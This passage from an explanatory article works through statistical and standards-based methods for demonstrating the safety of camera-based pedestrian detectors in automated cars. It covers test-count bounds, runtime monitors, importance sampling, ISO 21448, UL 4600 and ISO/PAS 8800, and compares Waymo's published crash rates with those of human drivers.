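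AMLAS, the method behind SMIRK's safety case, has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. In the data stage, engineers check whether the data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and for this they need to know the conditions under which the detector has to work. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) proposes writing those conditions into the requirement. Under this requirement, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near it in their correct position under every condition on a defined list.

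Shahbeigi and colleagues list 22 things that can degrade a camera image, in five groups. Combining the possible states within each group gives grids of 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 situations, or 252 in all. These grids leave out combinations across groups, such as a scratched lens with a saturated sensor, even though low sun on a scratched lens is worse than either problem alone. Combining all five grids would give about 81 million situations, and the paper leaves a method for choosing the most critical ones to future work.

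Covering a combination also doesn't ensure that the network learns the right thing from it. If most photographs of wheelchair users show hospital entrances, the network may respond to the entrance instead of the person. Salay and Czarnecki therefore require engineers to analyse why the network passed or failed a test, which is difficult when people can't interpret the network.

For cases outside all these classes, Salay and Czarnecki note that some unseen examples, such as a familiar street in snow, can be labelled automatically from similar known ones. They suggest arguing that nearly every case that matters for safety is either known or can be labelled this way.

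To help check this argument, engineers can use an estimate that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. If they sort $n$ random encounters into kinds, and $m$ kinds occur exactly once, the probability that the next encounter is of a new kind is about $m/n$. If 50 kinds occur once among 100,000 encounters, for example, about one encounter in 2,000 will be of a new kind. To stay within one dangerous miss per million encounters, the car could miss at most one in 500 of these new cases, even if it made no other mistakes. A network may well recognise most people of a kind it has never seen, but engineers can't test it on kinds that nobody has thought of. The estimate also depends on how finely they sort the encounters.

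### Three million encounters without a miss

Suppose the car dangerously misses a pedestrian with probability $p$ at each encounter, independently of the others. The probability of no such miss in $n$ encounters is $(1-p)^n$. For 95 per cent confidence, engineers find the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

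The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A limit of one dangerous miss in a million encounters requires about 3 million encounters without a dangerous miss. One such miss raises the number required to about 4.7 million, and two raise it to about 6.3 million.

Three million video frames wouldn't be enough, because at 25 frames a second they amount to only 33 hours of video, and hundreds of consecutive frames may show the same person. The encounters also have to represent the streets where the car will drive. Burton's measured failure rate weights every test input equally, so it matches the real failure rate only if each situation occurs about as often in the tests as in traffic.

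Even a perfectly representative test provides little evidence about small groups. If wheelchair users make up 0.5 per cent of the 3 million encounters, the test includes 15,000 encounters with them. If the car misses none of them, the same formula gives an upper limit of one in 5,000 on its miss rate for wheelchair users, 200 times the limit for pedestrians overall. To demonstrate a limit of one in a million for wheelchair users, engineers would need 3 million encounters with wheelchair users alone.

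Fixing a failure also complicates the statistical argument. Salay and Czarnecki interpret ISO 26262 as requiring engineers to assess every failed test carefully, because software errors on known inputs can be eliminated. Developers can retrain the network on the failed image, but the image is then no longer an independent test. Retraining can also change how the network handles other images, so strictly speaking the count of 3 million starts again.

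### A monitor that catches nine errors in ten

A runtime monitor can reduce the amount of testing the detector needs. If the monitor catches 90 per cent of dangerous misses early enough for the car to stop, the detector can make ten times as many as it could without the monitor. The detector's limit becomes one dangerous miss in 100,000 encounters, which engineers can demonstrate with about 300,000 encounters without a miss.

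But they also have to show that the monitor catches at least 90 per cent of dangerous misses. If it catches all $k$ misses in a test, 95 per cent confidence requires $0.9^k$ to be below 0.05, so $k$ must be at least 29. A detector that misses one pedestrian in 100,000 takes 2.9 million encounters, on average, to produce 29 misses. Waiting for them to occur naturally would take almost as much testing as the monitor was supposed to save.

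Engineers can avoid this by provoking errors with glare, fog or simulated faults. In simulation, the FAME monitor caught 29 of 31 rule violations. If those runs count as independent trials, its catch rate is at least 81 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, the detector would need about 570,000 encounters without a miss. Each of the two bounds has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so confidence in both together may be as low as 90 per cent.

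Errors on the road may differ from those provoked in testing. Suppose the monitor catches 90 per cent of the misses caused by glare and fog but, like the detector, fails to recognise wheelchair users. If wheelchair users account for a fifth of the real misses, the monitor catches only 72 per cent overall, and the car dangerously misses 2.8 pedestrians in a million. Burton warns that some kinds of missed detection may have no effective runtime check. Protection against those has to come entirely from the data and the design.

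### Testing where failures are likely

Spanfelner and colleagues suggest choosing tests based on the conditions that make a sensor fail. Engineers list these conditions, test combinations of them and measure the error rate. They then estimate how often an error would coincide with the other conditions needed to cause harm, and compare the result with the rate of safety-goal violations they have defined as acceptable. The tests must use the real output of the earlier processing stages, including its measurement errors, because the detector will never receive ideal data in traffic.

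To keep the number of tests manageable, Spanfelner and colleagues would leave out combinations that occur rarely enough. Leaving out any one of them is reasonable, but the risk adds up. If engineers leave out 1,000 combinations that each occur in one encounter in a million, the car will meet one of them in every thousand encounters. Their proposal lets the company set the acceptable rate at first, though they hope manufacturers and suppliers will later agree on a common one. Independent assessors would evaluate the testing process instead of the algorithm.

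Simulation can concentrate on dangerous situations and then correct for having done so. Dietterich recommends drawing scenarios $s$ from a distribution $Q$ in which harm is common, and weighting each result by how likely the scenario is in normal operation, $P$:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(s_i)\,\frac{P(s_i)}{Q(s_i)}$$

Here $h$ is 1 if the run ends in harm and 0 otherwise. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van in one real encounter in 10,000, but in half of the simulated runs. Each of those runs gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If ten of 1,000 runs end in a collision, all of them involving such a pedestrian, the estimate is 10 × 0.0002/1,000, or two collisions per million encounters. In one of Dietterich's examples, about detecting runways, 57.2 per cent of the samples from a targeted search were failures, compared with 0.6 per cent of random samples.

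Computing the weights requires knowing $P$. If pedestrians step out from behind vans in one encounter in 1,000 on a street full of delivery traffic, the real collision rate there is ten times the estimate. A situation missing from the simulator contributes nothing to the estimate, however dangerous it is.

### After the car is released

Spanfelner and colleagues require the company to keep checking its estimate once customers are using the system. Suppose a fleet has 2 million encounters a month, so engineers expect two dangerous misses. If they find six, the estimate was probably wrong, because six or more would occur in only about one month in 60 if the estimate were correct. They then have to find the cause and perhaps restrict where the cars drive.

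Developers may not find out about a miss. If the detector misses a wheelchair user who sees the car coming and stops, there is no crash and possibly no report. Salay and Czarnecki suggest that cars save images on which the detector has low confidence, so that developers can add them to the data set. They also mention a proposal to run two different driving systems in one car and record cases where the systems disagree. Neither method catches a case where both systems confidently miss the same person.

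Dietterich recommends counting anomalies and near misses because they can reveal a new kind of failure before it hurts anyone. In May 2026, for example, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handled construction sites. According to *Data*, a news report on tucson.com, federal crash records listed no Waymo incident in Phoenix related to freeway construction, so those records alone would not have given the company a reason to pause there.

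AMLAS helps less at this stage. Chen and colleagues observe that it focuses on development, and that it supports monitoring after release but doesn't fully address systems that keep learning or adapting.

### What the standards require

ISO 21448 applies directly to a detector that misses wheelchair users without malfunctioning. It requires developers to look for triggering conditions, set an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk, and define validation targets, which are the test results that would justify accepting that risk. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) lists several principles for choosing the criterion. One is a positive risk balance, in which the system prevents more harm than it causes. Another is to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

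These duties also apply to some components that need only ordinary quality management under ISO 26262. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm analysed software that determines whether a driver may take their hands off the wheel. Their ISO 26262 analysis assigned the software no safety integrity level because the driver remains responsible for the car. But if the software wrongly permits hands-off driving, the driver may let go just when the car needs steering, so ISO 21448 still required an assessment of the remaining risk.

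ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds requirements for artificial intelligence, including monitoring during operation and checks on the quality and coverage of the data. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, is built around the safety case for an autonomous vehicle. It lists topics that the case must address but prescribes no particular test or acceptable crash rate. Developers must define safety performance indicators, measurements that can expose a false claim in the safety case after release. For the pedestrian detector, one indicator could be the number of people that lidar detects but the camera misses.

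UN Regulation 157 covers only lane keeping, so WP.29, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations, has also worked on a regulation for automated driving systems in general, which it aimed to adopt in mid-2026. The forum's guidelines for assessing such systems combine an audit of the manufacturer's safety management with simulation, track tests, tests on public roads and reports from vehicles in service. Combining methods makes sense when the specification is incomplete, because each method can find problems that the others miss.

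None of these documents supplies a figure such as one miss in a million. Engineers have to derive it from a limit for the whole vehicle. Dietterich gives one death in 100 million hours as an example of an acceptable risk for a truck on a freeway. Suppose, for illustration, that the city car has the same limit, one encounter an hour, and one death for every 100 dangerous misses:

$$\frac{10^{-8}\ \text{deaths per hour}}{1\ \text{encounter per hour} \times 0.01\ \text{deaths per miss}} = 10^{-6}\ \text{misses per encounter}$$

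If the car instead has ten encounters an hour and one miss in ten is fatal, the limit falls to one miss in 100 million, and testing requires 300 million encounters without a miss. Both calculations leave out any deaths the car could cause other than by missing a pedestrian.

Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, criticise the standards for not explaining this step. Their framework, SIFAD, comes from the development of a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h without the driver watching the road. They write that, for systems at this level of automation and above, ISO 21448 suggests breaking the vehicle's limit down into component targets but is vague about how, and that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes this has already been done. Abbaspour and colleagues' analysis of hands-off driving supports the criticism, since they assumed,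 "for the purposes of this discussion", that the risk exceeded the acceptance criterion.

SIFAD's answer is to measure the uncertainty in each component and in the traffic around the car, then simulate many hazardous scenarios to estimate the risk for the whole vehicle. One of its examples shows how this can save testing. Three sensors watch for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians. Werling and colleagues estimate the miss probabilities as 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002, which allows for the uncertainty in such small counts. If the sensors fail independently, the car fails to brake with probability

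$$p = p_1p_2 + p_1p_3 + p_2p_3 - 2p_1p_2p_3 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-5}$$

Testing the finished car as a whole would take about 100,000 encounters to reach the same estimate, 100 times as many as in the example.

As with Mobileye's three systems, the saving depends on the sensors failing independently, which Werling and colleagues assume. If heavy spray blinded two sensors at once in one encounter in 10,000, the car would fail about ten times as often as the formula predicts. Yet there is a 90 per cent chance that this wouldn't happen even once in a test of 1,000 encounters.

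### The crash record of driverless fleets

Werling and colleagues also warn against the "approval trap" of building the car first and then trying to prove its safety by driving it. They expect this to require a substantial fleet and many years. Waymo now has a substantial fleet, so its crash record can test the safety case of the whole car, including the parts that no specification describes.

Waymo's own researchers, Kusano and colleagues, have published two comparisons of its driverless cars with human drivers. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the first covered 7.1 million miles. The second, published in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

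In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published an independent comparison. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*, the IIHS researchers started with 736 reports of crashes involving automated vehicles between 2021 and 2024. They kept the 22 per cent or so that a human driver would probably have reported to the police. They could calculate a meaningful crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company had supplied its mileage.

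| Comparison with human drivers | Driverless miles | Result for Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | 80% lower rate of crashes with a reported injury, 55% lower rate of police-reported crashes |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | 88% fewer claims for property damage, 92% fewer for injury |
| IIHS, 2026 | about 50 million | 68% lower rate of police-reportable crashes, 81% lower rate of injury crashes |
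| Waymo, September 2026 | 271 million | 82% fewer injury crashes |

The figures for insurance claims come from an earlier study that *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises. Waymo also had 86 per cent fewer property damage claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance, so its advantage doesn't come only from being compared with old cars. The figure for 271 million miles is Waymo's own claim, reported in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026).

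The IIHS counted 64 driverless crashes, and TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. If the 64 crashes were independent random events, the 95 per cent interval for Waymo's rate is roughly 0.99 to 1.63, or 60 to 76 per cent below the human rate. This interval accounts only for chance variation in the number of Waymo's crashes. The researchers also had to judge which crashes a human driver would have reported, and errors in those judgements could move the result in either direction.

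The comparison is with human drivers on average, including drunk and drowsy ones, so it doesn't show that Waymo's cars match the careful and competent driver that British law requires. But several kinds of data agree and the differences are large, which is good evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer ordinary crashes than human drivers in the places studied.

### Does a good record make written rules unnecessary?

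The fleet data strongly supports the claim that a car can achieve a low crash rate even though nobody has completely specified its perception. This claim is part of a broader argument that engineers should stop worrying about specifications and count crashes. That argument is also based on the fact that people receive driving licences without defining a pedestrian, and on the view that what matters in the end is how many people a car hurts.

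Waymo's cars check their planned paths against written rules, so the company's safety record doesn't show that partial specifications are unnecessary. Nobody outside the company knows what the record would be without those checks.

The evidence is also much weaker for severe crashes. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports the company's latest claim, but such percentages can rest on very few events. In 68.6 million miles in Phoenix, Waymo's rate of crashes with serious injuries or a death was 0.01 per million miles, against an expected 0.10 for human drivers. At two decimal places, 0.01 corresponds to a single crash, where human drivers would have had about seven. The 95 per cent interval for one crash extends up to 0.08 per million miles, so the data is consistent with a reduction of anywhere from about 20 per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

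Traffic deaths are rarer still, at a little over one per 100 million miles in the United States. A fleet would therefore need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its rate is no higher. Waymo has driven that far, but in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of one of its cars, fell and was fatally hit by another vehicle. A raw count of deaths includes such cases, in which the driverless car may have done nothing wrong.

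Software updates make the problem harder, because most of the miles belong to earlier versions. Waymo drove about 15 million miles a month in early 2026. If it updated the software and then drove for a month without a serious crash, the new version's serious-crash rate could still be as high as 0.2 per million miles, twice the human figure for Phoenix. Engineers can add the old miles to the new ones only if they have reason to believe the update made nothing worse. Written rules help because developers can rerun every test based on them before a new version reaches the street.

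A good record in one city may not carry over to another. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent below that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71 per cent below in Los Angeles and 35 per cent below in San Francisco, but 4 per cent above in Austin. The IIHS cautions that the Austin sample was small, so the true rate there could be below that of human drivers. Austin's school district also counted 19 illegal passes of its buses by Waymo's cars. A comparison of crashes would leave out any pass that didn't end in a collision, but engineers could have used the Texas rule to test for illegal passes before the first car arrived.
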